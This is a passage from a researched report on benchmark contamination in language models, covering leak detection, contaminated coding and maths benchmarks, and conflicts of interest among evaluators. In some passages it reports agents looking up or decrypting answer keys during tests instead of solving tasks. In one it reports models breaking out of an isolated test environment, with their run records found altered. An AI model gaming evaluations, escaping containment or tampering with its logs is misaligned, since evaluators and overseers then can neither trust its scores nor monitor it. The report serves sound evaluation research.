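Benchmark material can also enter training through the developer's own work. Many benchmarks come with practice questions meant for training, and OpenAI reported using those from MATH and GSM8K, a school mathematics test, to train GPT-4. This is legitimate, but it makes comparisons with models that had no such practice unfair. Developers also train on synthetic data, which is written by other models and may include reworded test questions. The usual filter checks for long runs of words that match the test, so it can miss paraphrases.

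A developer can repeatedly tune a model to a benchmark without using leaked text, by saving many versions during training and keeping the one that scores best. Blum and Hardt studied this problem. Their remedy depends on an operator who controls the feedback, but when the answer key is public, a developer can score its own models as often as it likes.

Agents can also find published answers during a test, without having trained on them. Kapoor and colleagues examined records of agents' runs and found that some agents had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, and looked up the answer instead of doing the task.

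### Looking for traces of the test

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, examined 31 open models for signs that they had seen GSM8K or MATH. They showed a model the beginning of a problem with its solution and checked whether it could supply the next five tokens (words or pieces of words) exactly. They did this at five places in each problem. A capable model will sometimes guess right, so they had ChatGPT reword the problems and measured how much worse the model did on the new versions:

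$$\delta = \frac{M_{\text{original}} - M_{\text{reworded}}}{M_{\text{original}}}.$$

Here $M$ is the share of correct continuations. In their worked example, a model gets 38.47% on the original practice questions and 21.52% on the reworded ones, so $\delta$ is about 44%. Rewording might make any text harder to predict, so they calculated $\delta$ separately for the practice and test questions and subtracted the test value from the practice value. A large positive difference suggests the model trained on the practice questions, and a clearly negative one suggests it trained on the test questions.

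By this measure, about half of the models may have trained on practice questions. One small model, Qwen-1.8B, continued the text perfectly at all five places in 223 practice problems from GSM8K and in 25 test problems from MATH.

The method cannot distinguish a model that has seen both sets of questions equally often from one that has seen neither, because the difference is close to zero in both cases. Evidence that a model has seen test questions also doesn't show how much its score rose as a result. MATH has 5,000 test problems, so even if Qwen-1.8B got all 25 of those answers from memorization, they would add only half a percentage point to its score. It may have partly memorized many more.

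### Writing a twin

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on scores directly in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Like Recht and colleagues with ImageNet, they wrote a new version of an old test, GSM8K, and compared the results. The new test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems in the same style, all written by people without help from a language model.

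The comparison is useful only if the two tests are equally hard, so the team matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers. When 19 people tried to pick the new problem out of a group of five, they were right 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Other volunteers solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new test was, if anything, slightly easier.

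Some models nevertheless scored up to 8% worse on it. The Phi and Mistral families showed a gap at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or none. Models with larger gaps also tended to assign higher probability to the text of GSM8K, as one would expect if they had memorised some of it, but the rank correlation was only 0.36.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that leaked questions only partly explain the gaps. Math-Shepherd, one of the models with the largest gaps, did not assign especially high probability to the text of the old questions. Its developers had used synthetic data to train a second model that graded its reasoning, and Zhang's team suspects that information about the solutions reached Math-Shepherd this way. The Llemma models' published training data contained a few GSM8K problems, but these models showed hardly any gap.

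The best models may show no gap because their developers filtered the data well, or because the models saw the questions but could have solved new ones anyway. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and it seems unlikely that the company filtered the data for that model alone. A twin test can't show which explanation is right, since it measures only the size of the gap. It also becomes less useful over time because its questions can leak. The team had to send GSM1k to closed models through their APIs, and kept a few problems back in case it leaked.

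### Planting the test on purpose

Researchers who control the training data can establish whether leaked answers cause higher scores. Schaeffer and colleagues trained small models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test. Models trained on up to about 10 copies did hardly better than models trained on none, which solved almost no problems. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum.

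Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, but none of the models had learned any mathematics. When the team reworded the problems or changed the numbers, performance fell back to almost zero for every model size and number of copies.

A subtler measure reacts much sooner. The test loss records how badly a model predicts the text of the official solutions, and it usually falls with the computing power $C$ spent on training, roughly as

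$$L(C) = E + C_0\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

The second term shrinks towards zero as $C$ grows, so $E$ is the lowest loss that any amount of training could reach. For clean data, the team estimated $E$ at about 3.6. With one copy of the test in the training data, almost all the models reached a lower loss than that, but the copy did not help them solve the problems. By this estimate, one copy lowers the loss more than unlimited clean training would, though the estimate extrapolates far beyond the very small models used to fit the curve.

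The difference comes from the length of the solutions. A model that recites from memory has to get every token right. If it has a 99% chance of getting each one right, it will complete a 100-token solution about 37% of the time and a 400-token solution less than 2% of the time. Evaluators can exploit this by raising the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of each token more random. This cut scores by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated models, compared with a factor of about two in models with little contamination.

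It is hard to say how much contamination would matter for a commercial model. A hundred copies of MATH come to about 140 million tokens, which is 2% of what the largest model in the experiment trained on but only about 0.0014% of a ten-trillion-token training run. The team found that adding fresh text weakens the effect of contamination, which suggests that the share matters. But larger models memorise more readily, so the same share could affect them more. The models in the experiment can also barely do arithmetic, so their results can't show how memorisation and real skill combine.

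*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment on a model with seven billion parameters. Fine-tuning (a short final round of training) on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of each of six benchmarks produced an average score of 53.3%, compared with 42.5% after fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples. Three copies were enough here, perhaps because they came at the end of training and the model could already do a fair amount of mathematics. The gain ranged from nothing on one competition test to 18 points on another.

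Inflation on this scale would invalidate a claim that a model has reached a certain score, but rankings may still hold. If most developers' models have seen the same tests, their scores will rise more or less together. Zhu found that leaving out benchmarks suspected of contamination hardly changed the order of the models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two rankings. But it changed Zhu's estimate of the annual rate of price decline by 0.49 log points, which is large relative to the estimate of 0.73.

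### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, a 2023 programming benchmark, takes its tasks from real fixes to 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a problem that a user reported on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and that a programmer later fixed. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own. Its fix must pass every test in two sets, which the model never sees. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and the other checks that everything else still works.

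Some of these tasks were unfair because the report was too vague or the checks accepted only one particular solution. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. Scores on this subset, called SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models. The 50-task version on the Princeton leaderboard comes from the same subset.

Progress had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to problems with the tasks. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. Another team rechecked any problems they reported.

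They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. The most common, in 35.5%, was a check that rejected correct solutions because they differed from the original in some detail. In one task, the checks look for a function with a particular name that the report never mentions, so a correct repair fails unless the model happens to choose that name. In another 18.8%, the checks covered work that the model had no way of knowing about. For example, one original repair fixed three problems, but the task described only one.

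The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which were ones a strong model found hard. Unfair tasks are hard, so they would be overrepresented in that group. The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A flawless programmer who failed only those 82 would score 83.6%, so the leading models had very little left to gain by honest means.

But some models were passing tasks they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the checks required a setting that the report didn't clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from a later version of the software, apparently learned from the project's release notes and not from the benchmark. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score's entire improvement over the six months, although some of the solutions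 may have been lucky guesses.

OpenAI then tested for contamination more broadly. It gave GPT-5 the full details of each task and had it question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 rounds to see what they could recall. A separate model rated how much new detail each reply contained, another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away, and people reviewed the strongest cases that OpenAI published. For at least some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original repair or exact wording from the task description. In one case, Google's model did this when given little more than the task's identification number.

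This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the material, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. OpenAI reports that models are more likely to solve tasks they have seen, but it doesn't say how much more likely, or in how many of the 500 tasks it found strong contamination. OpenAI was judging its competitors' models as well as its own, though it published exchanges that readers can compare with the original repairs.

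Readers can check the flawed tasks even more easily, because the reports, repairs and checks are all public. FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark whose questions are mostly private. Outsiders can see models' work on only its ten public questions, and only people with access can look for errors in the rest. But publication did not make the audit quick or cheap. These tasks still passed the first review, which took about 5,000 individual readings, and the second review came 18 months later, from a company with plenty of money and engineers.

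OpenAI has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and has urged other developers to do the same. It recommends the public part of a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's contamination check found fewer and milder cases there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix. For future tests, it advises authors to password-protect their files and developers to filter out anything that contains a canary string, a marker that identifies test material.

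## Published benchmarks with protections, 2021 to 2026

OpenAI recommended canary strings and password-protected files, two of several ways to publish a benchmark while slowing its spread into training data. Most of these methods guard against accidents, such as a web crawler picking up a test, and few would stop a developer that wanted to train on it. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) explicitly assumes "sincere actors", meaning developers who want clean test data and won't try to cheat, because they need reliable evaluations too. This assumption is plausible for tests a company uses to make its own decisions, but less so for scores it advertises.

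### Marking and locking the files

A canary string is a long random code that a benchmark's owner puts in every test file. BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks that a group led by Google researchers began assembling in 2021, was an early benchmark to use one. A developer can search its training data for the code and delete every document that contains it. Outsiders can also test a finished model by giving it the first few digits of the code and checking whether it completes the rest. A code of 32 hexadecimal digits has more than $10^{36}$ possible values, so a model that completes it correctly was almost certainly trained on text that contains it.

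A model's ability to complete a benchmark's canary string is weak evidence of whether it saw the questions. People also quote the string when they discuss contamination, so a model can learn it without seeing the questions. Someone who copies a question into a forum post usually leaves the string out, so a model can also see the question without the string, and a filter that looks for the string will miss the copy. The string is easy to add, but it only works if developers filter for it. As Jacovi and colleagues note, OpenAI found in 2023 that contamination had made BIG-bench unusable for OpenAI's purposes.

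Encryption keeps a test out of training data even if the model's developer does nothing to exclude it. Jacovi and his co-authors suggest putting the test in a password-protected archive and publishing the password beside it. A researcher can open the archive in seconds, while a crawler collects only scrambled text. Compression without a password isn't enough, because some crawling systems unpack compressed files automatically. Websites that host datasets would also have to stop displaying test questions in their online viewers, and researchers would have to stop printing them in papers.

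Anyone who uploads a decrypted copy undoes the protection. Jacovi and his co-authors therefore add a licence that forbids distributing adapted versions. They concede that decrypting a file may not count as adapting it under local copyright law, and they intend the licence mainly to encourage honest users to keep the files encrypted. An owner could instead write a licence that forbids training on the test, but enforcing it would require finding out that a developer had broken it, which is difficult when the training data is a trade secret.

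### Publishing the questions without the answers

An owner can also release the questions and keep the answer key private, as Kaggle does. A developer that wants to cheat then has to produce the answers itself. This was a serious obstacle when answering hard questions meant hiring experts, but a developer can now have a strong model answer many of them.

A company can even train on test questions by accident. Jacovi and his co-authors describe a case in which the questions arrive among customers' requests, and the company has them labelled for training without realising they belong to a benchmark.

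To keep the answers hidden, the owner has to run a scoring server for as long as people use the test, and if human graders score the answers, the owner may have to pay them for every evaluation. Researchers often avoid the server. Jacovi and his co-authors randomly picked five datasets with leaderboards and found an average of 4.2 models per dataset whose developers had used the public development questions instead of submitting to the server. Hiding the answers also makes mistakes harder to find. The worst faults in SWE-bench Verified were in the checks that decide whether an answer is right, which outsiders could not have examined if OpenAI had kept them private.

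### Watermarks in the wording

A statistical watermark is a pattern in word choice that readers don't notice. Before releasing a benchmark, its owner has a language model reword the questions. At each word, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves, and the rewording model is slightly more likely to choose green words. A model that trains on enough of this text picks up some of the same bias.

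To test for this, the owner asks a model to predict the next word at many points in the questions and counts how often it picks a green one. A model that has never seen the text has no knowledge of the key, so it should pick green about half the time. If it makes $N$ predictions and $g$ of them are green, the distance from chance in standard deviations is

$$z = \frac{g - N/2}{\sqrt{N}/2}.$$

With 10,000 predictions, 5,200 green words would be four standard deviations above chance, which would happen by luck about once in 30,000 tests. Unlike Xu and colleagues' method, this test doesn't need to compare practice questions with test questions.

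In 2023, Jacovi and his co-authors described watermarking test data as unexplored. In 2025, Sander and colleagues tried it in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, using one-billion-parameter models they trained from scratch. When contamination had raised scores on a set of school science questions by 5%, their test found a pattern that would occur by chance about one time in a thousand.

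The method can only detect a leak after it has happened. It also requires next-word predictions, which developers of closed models may not provide. It can't help a benchmark that is already public in its original wording. A developer acting in bad faith could also reword the questions again before training, which would weaken the pattern.

### Questions newer than the model

A developer, even a dishonest one, cannot train a model on questions that have not been written yet, so some benchmarks keep adding new ones. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared, so evaluators can limit a model's test to problems published after its training cutoff, the date on which its training data ends. LiveBench applies the idea more broadly, regularly adding questions based on recent mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles. The protection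 depends on an accurate cutoff date, and outsiders usually have to trust the developer to report it.

Each new model has a later cutoff, so the questions soon become too old to test new models. Jacovi and his co-authors call this an expensive cat-and-mouse game. Comparing two models is harder because the questions have to be newer than both cutoffs. Suppose a benchmark adds 30 problems a month, and an evaluator wants to compare models with January and September cutoffs. By the end of December, only about 90 problems are new to both, and a success rate on 90 problems can be off by 10 percentage points either way. One month's contests may also be harder than another's, so scores from different months are not directly comparable. The evaluator has to rerun the older model on the newer problems, if it is still available.

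Turning questions into templates is a cheaper way to make them new. The owner of an arithmetic test can change the numbers for each round of testing, give every model the same version, and publish that version afterwards. This method would have exposed the small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained on copies of MATH, which failed almost completely when the numbers changed. But it works only where a program can calculate the new answer, and a developer that knows the template can train on thousands of variations.

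New questions can also leak in less obvious ways. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) classify leaks by what reaches the model: the question itself, the material its author used, the outcome it asks about, the general pattern of such questions, or an answer found during the test. They argue that keeping a test secret prevents only leaks of the question itself. For instance, a private medical test based on published case reports is contaminated from the start if the model was trained on those reports.

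A leaked outcome can spoil a test of research ability. Suppose an evaluator asks models to invent a training method as good as one researchers recently published. A model trained on the publication may recall the method, so its success is weak evidence that it could have invented the method itself. Rewording the task wouldn't help. The evaluator would need another discovery that the model hasn't read about, and those are scarcer than contest problems.

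### SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro combines several of these protections. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, released it in September 2025. Like SWE-bench Verified, it tests a model's changes to real software with checks that the model hasn't seen. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) divides the benchmark's 1,865 tasks into three parts.

| Part | Tasks | Source | What Scale publishes |
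|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Tasks, checks and scores |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Neither tasks nor scores |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases bought from startups | Scores only |

The open-source projects all have copyleft licences, which let anyone use and change the code but generally require modified versions to be distributed on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect companies with closed models to leave such code out of their training data to avoid legal trouble, and Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* calls the licence a "legal deterrent". The licence doesn't stop a crawler from collecting the code, so the protection depends on how much developers fear a lawsuit. It is also unsettled whether training a model on copyleft code triggers the licence at all.

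The licences may have helped. OpenAI found less leakage than in SWE-bench Verified when it checked in February 2026, though the tasks were also newer, which could explain some of the difference. But Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that developers had begun to put warnings beside their own scores. OpenAI mentioned evidence of memorisation when it announced GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and Anthropic disclosed in announcing Claude Opus 4.7 that its screens had flagged some of the tasks.

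The best score on the public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. About a third of that rise could have come from running the same model differently, rather than from better models or leakage, because GPT-5 scored 23.3% in Scale's first results but 41.8% at its high reasoning setting.

OpenAI audited the public part in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running the checks and studying failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision on each. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public part), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, five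 months after making it.

Many of the faults resembled those in SWE-bench Verified, where checks required unstated details and descriptions left out requirements. Some descriptions were misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description specified one space and the hidden check required two. Other checks were too lenient and passed incomplete repairs. Scale had tried to prevent these faults by having people rewrite the descriptions, list the requirements and review the checks.

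The faults make the best model's score of 80.3% hard to interpret. In the agents' review, lenient checks were the problem in 4.1% of tasks. Even a perfect programmer should usually fail the other faulty tasks, roughly 23% of the total, and would therefore score about 77%. The best model scored higher, so either the audit was too harsh or the model passed some of these tasks by guessing the missing details or by remembering or finding the original repair.

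Ganhotra criticizes OpenAI for publishing its findings without saying which tasks it had judged broken. Readers can inspect any of the 731 tasks, but they can't recalculate a model's score on the sound tasks without repeating the audit. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard come with an audit trail that includes the results of reviews, checks for leakage and a separate score for any cleaner subset. OpenAI could supply this with little effort, since it has already done the work.

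### Who can check the other two parts

Only Scale can audit all of the held-out and commercial parts. The startups know their own code, but Scale wrote the tasks. Scale used the same process for all three parts, so the private ones probably have similar faults. If 30% of their tasks were broken too, that would be about 257 held-out tasks and 83 commercial ones. OpenAI could audit the public part, but Scale could hardly give it the private parts without spoiling them as tests of OpenAI's models. An auditor who doesn't build models could review the private parts under a confidentiality agreement, although for the commercial part Scale would also have to respect its contracts with the startups.

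Scale keeps the held-out part to check for overfitting to the public part, but Scale Labs does not plan to publish the held-out results on the public leaderboards. Outsiders therefore can't compare scores on the two parts, which would be the most informative check on the rise to 80.3%.

Even if Scale published the comparison, it would need careful interpretation. If the tasks were independent, scores around 80% on parts with 731 and 858 tasks would rarely differ by more than four percentage points by chance. But the two parts draw on only 11 and 12 projects respectively, and Scale found that models solved fewer than 10% of tasks in some projects and more than half in others. If average scores vary between projects with a standard deviation of 15 points, the two parts could differ by 12 points because of which projects went into each. Scale could address this by tracking whether the gap widens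 with newer models, since the difference in difficulty stays the same.

A small gap would not rule out contamination either. The held-out tasks are secret, but they come from public projects, so a model may have been trained on the original repairs. This leak of source material, which Angulo and colleagues describe, could raise scores on both parts equally.

The commercial part avoids this problem because its code is private. Models score lower on it. On Scale's website, Claude Opus 4.1 falls from 22.7% on the public part to 17.8% on the commercial one, and GPT-5 falls from 23.1% to 14.9%. The paper reports a much larger drop for GPT-5 at its high setting, from 41.8% to 15.7%. Scale ran some models with a limit of 50 steps and a capped budget and others with 250 steps and no cap, so the larger drop may partly reflect different limits. Business software could also be harder to repair. The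 scores are consistent with contamination of the public part but aren't enough to determine its extent.

By October 2026, Scale Labs was listing a second version of the benchmark. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on it, which left almost no room to distinguish the best models.

Two newer programming benchmarks avoid tasks taken from a project's history. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) had engineers write 100 new change requests for real software and released 24 of them. Each request's grading program had to give full marks to the reference solution and none to the unchanged software. Nearly half of the grading programs also had to score other test cases correctly, such as lazy solutions and attempts to trick the grader. In *ViBench 2.0*, Catasta (2026) describes a test from the software company Replit in which agents build 17 web products, eight of which are public.

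This means there was no original repair for a model to have read. But outsiders can check less, because only 24 of Pigott's tasks are public. If each counted as passed or failed, a model's score on them could be off by as much as 20 points either way, so someone who reran them could detect only a very large error in the full result.

### When the model finds the answers

Kapoor and colleagues found that models can also obtain answers during the test. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied the fix from the project's history. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a technical report on a scientific AI model, describes altering the official test environment to prevent this. The change is sensible, but it means two scores on the same benchmark may come from different environments, only one of which contained the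 answers.

A model that can search the web may still find answers that have been removed from the test environment. BrowseComp consists of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online, and its answer key is public in encrypted form. In March 2026, Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's score after an improved detection system flagged 11 questions that the model had solved in unintended ways while working as a team of agents. It had found leaked answers to nine of them. For the other two, it recognised that the question came from a test, identified the test as BrowseComp and decrypted the answers.

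Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran the 11 questions. The model still got eight right, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, reports a corresponding correction from 82.62% to 82.07%, or about seven questions. These corrections are too small to change conclusions about either model.

The two recovered answer keys are still troubling for people who publish encrypted tests. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that the model tried the same on 16 other questions, but technical obstacles stopped it. Anthropic did not class this as a safety failure because nobody had restricted how the model could search. Nobody at the company had tried to cheat. Jacovi's method of leaving the password beside the encrypted file relies on crawlers not trying to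 open the file, but an agent that can write and run programs may try.

A test of web research requires internet access, so evaluators cannot prevent leaks by disconnecting the model. They can block pages known to contain answers, but they have to keep the list up to date and will miss new leaks. They can also read the records of each run, as Anthropic did with the help of software, but these records are not always reliable. Angulo and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which models broke out of the isolated environment for a test of hacking ability, and investigators found that the models' records had been altered. Accounts differ on whether the models reached an answer key.

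A benchmark's owner can't rule out such leaks in advance, because they depend on which model someone tests, with which tools and on what day. Angulo and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report their precautions with every score, and to write "unknown" where they didn't check. They had two people check what 41 documents, including developers' reports and research papers, disclosed about contamination. No document addressed all five kinds of leak. The two readers often disagreed about whether a kind of leak was relevant to a document, so evaluators reporting their own precautions might disagree too.

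## Privately held benchmarks and leaderboards, 2023 to 2026

Canary strings, licences and encryption only slow the spread of a published test. Some benchmark owners keep nearly all their questions private and publish little except the scores. This stops web crawlers from collecting the questions, but the developers of closed models can still see them.

### Sending secret questions through an API

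The owner of a private benchmark usually keeps the questions and the answer key on its own computers. To test a closed model, the owner sends each question to the developer's API and compares the answer with the key. The developer doesn't receive the key, but a single complete run gives it every question in readable form.

A developer that searched its logs for the test questions would probably find them, because several hundred research-level mathematics problems sent from one account with identical instructions are easy to recognise. To get the answers, it could have a strong model attempt each question many times and keep the answers that recur.

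*Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) calls this "indirect data leaking". The paper reviews earlier research on closed models and uses OpenAI's data policy to work out how much test data researchers had sent in a form the company could train on. Some leaked data when they could have avoided it. Others tested open models on a whole benchmark and closed ones on only a sample, which made the comparison less reliable.

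Even careful benchmark owners sometimes have to choose between protecting a test and using it. In 2025, Epoch AI wanted to test three expensive models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on FrontierMath, its mostly private mathematics benchmark, but none of the models had an API. *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes how Epoch AI staff entered the secret problems by hand into the companies' web apps and marked the answers themselves.

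Benchmark owners can choose which company runs an open-weight model. Epoch AI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 through a third-party host, Fireworks, "for data security". According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the model did equally well on public benchmarks there, but the service failed so often that the team scored only a random sample of 100 of the 290 problems. The smaller sample made the standard error about 70% larger.

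With closed models, secrecy rests on the developer's promise or a contract, unless both sides agree to use an enclave.

### SEAL and evaluators that sell training data

In May 2024, Scale AI, the company behind SWE-bench Pro, launched its SEAL leaderboards, named after its Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab. *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests* describes four tests, covering programming, Spanish, following instructions and fifth-grade mathematics, each with roughly 1,000 secret examples. Scale tested 11 models from five developers. For every test except mathematics, people compared two models' responses and recorded which was better and by how much.

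Scale sells training data to some of the companies whose models it ranks. SiliconANGLE's *Scale AI publishes its first LLM Leaderboards* (2024) names OpenAI as a customer and reports that OpenAI's models came first in three of the four tests. OpenAI's models also led other rankings at the time, so these results are weak evidence of favouritism. But readers could not inspect the questions or answers to check for themselves.

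*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) identifies two risks in this kind of arrangement. The first is a financial conflict of interest, since a company that depends on a few large clients has a reason not to embarrass them. The second is that annotators may favor models trained on their own examples, even if everyone is honest. Suppose Scale's annotators like answers that open with a short summary, and they write training examples in that style. A client's model picks up the habit. If the same annotators later compare that model with a competitor's, they will tend to prefer the client's.

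Annotators' taste matters much less in a mathematics test with fixed answers. For the other tests, Scale could have people with no connection to its training business judge a sample of the same responses. If they ranked the models differently, Scale could publish the difference without releasing any prompts.

Scale AI's main safeguard addresses the risk that developers will see the test prompts when Scale sends them through the developers' APIs. Scale allows a model onto a leaderboard only the first time its developer encounters the prompts, so a developer can't train a later model on those prompts and have it ranked on them. To rank the later model, Scale needs new prompts, and scores on those aren't directly comparable with scores on the old ones.

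Scale AI makes exceptions for major launches if it thinks the risk of overfitting is low, and shows those models in grey with a warning. This is reasonable, but it weakens the rule for the launches readers care about most. The rule also doesn't address the conflict of interest, though Truong and colleagues report that Scale plans outside review, which could help.

### Who owned FrontierMath

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write original problems for it. Most of the problems take a specialist several hours, and some take days. A program checks the answers, which are often long numbers that a model is unlikely to guess. An outside estimate based on Epoch AI's job advertisements put the cost of building the benchmark between $400,000 and $2 million.

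The contributors to FrontierMath signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI told them not to send problems by email. Many believed that only Epoch AI would have the finished problem set. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2% on the benchmark. No earlier model had scored above 2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI's support for the benchmark became public the same day, in a footnote to a new version of the FrontierMath paper.

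The footnote did not mention that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned. It had access to the questions and solutions, except the solutions to a planned held-out set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

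Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was paying. It told some of them, but not systematically, and did not name the company. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that the organisation should have pushed harder to be open, especially with the mathematicians.

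OpenAI had agreed not to train on the FrontierMath problems, but only verbally. A written agreement would have been easier to enforce, though compliance would still have been hard to check. It would also have needed to cover more than training, since a company can use a test's scores to tune a model without training on the questions. OpenAI stated that it had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. This is more plausible because the benchmark was only a few months old, but outsiders could not verify it.

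Epoch AI had not yet finished the held-out set that could have provided a check. Besiroglu described the set as a safeguard that let Epoch AI verify results independently, but the project's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that the team was still developing it, and Epoch AI's clarification also describes it as unfinished. Glazer believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but would not vouch for the score until Epoch AI had run its own test.

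Such a test would not have exactly repeated OpenAI's in any case. OpenAI had used 180 problems from an early version of the benchmark, its own scaffold and possibly more computing power, while Epoch AI later used 290 problems. With these differences, two honest evaluators could have got quite different scores.

### What Epoch AI changed

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and it began to publish exactly which problems and solutions OpenAI had. By March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, the main part of the benchmark, and solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, a harder set added in 2025, it had the questions and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems and neither for the other 20.

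This made it possible to compare how OpenAI's models did on the two groups. The GPT-5.2 Pro figures come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model and part of the benchmark | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% (5 of 28) | 50% (10 of 20) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

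If OpenAI had trained on the solutions it had, its models should have scored higher on those problems than on the held-out ones. In Tier 4 they scored much lower, and Epoch AI saw no sign of overfitting in the GPT-5.2 Pro result. But the held-out problems may be easier, which could hide a small advantage from training on the solutions.

In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the held-out problems. Epoch AI notes that the difference is not statistically significant. But with only 53 held-out problems, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 points lower to 25 points higher. The comparison can rule out very large inflation, but it could easily miss an advantage of 15 points.

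Epoch AI could learn more by making the same comparison for other companies' models. Anthropic and Google did not have OpenAI's access, so any gap between their models' scores on the two groups of problems should mostly reflect a difference in difficulty. A larger gap for OpenAI's models would then be much stronger evidence of an unfair advantage. Even the held-out questions are not completely hidden from OpenAI, because Epoch AI sends them to OpenAI's servers when it tests OpenAI's models. It ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website because the API kept timing out.

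Other developers have helped pay for tests. xAI paid Epoch AI for its evaluation of Grok 4 and supplied computing credits. Epoch AI disclosed this on the results page and said it had signed no confidentiality agreement and would publish the results whatever they were. This support could still create a conflict of interest, but readers know about it from the start.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

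Before 2026, Epoch AI thought FrontierMath contained few errors. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and uses 10% as a cautious estimate of the true error rate.

In January 2026, the team found two faulty Tier 4 problems while testing GPT-5.2 Pro. One had an error in the grading program, and the other in the question itself. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a much larger, AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check these before the scores changed.

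On 12 June, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the team corrected 135 problems and removed 12, so 147 of the 350 problems (42%) were faulty. abvx's *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall* describes many of the errors as small slips, such as a wrong sign, an off-by-one count, or a correct solution copied wrongly into the marking program. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly helped find many of them.

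Small slips like these have a large effect because FrontierMath gives no partial credit. A wrong sign in the answer key turns every correct solution into a failure. If a share $f$ of the problems is faulty and a model never gets credit for those, its score is

$$s = (1-f)\,a,$$

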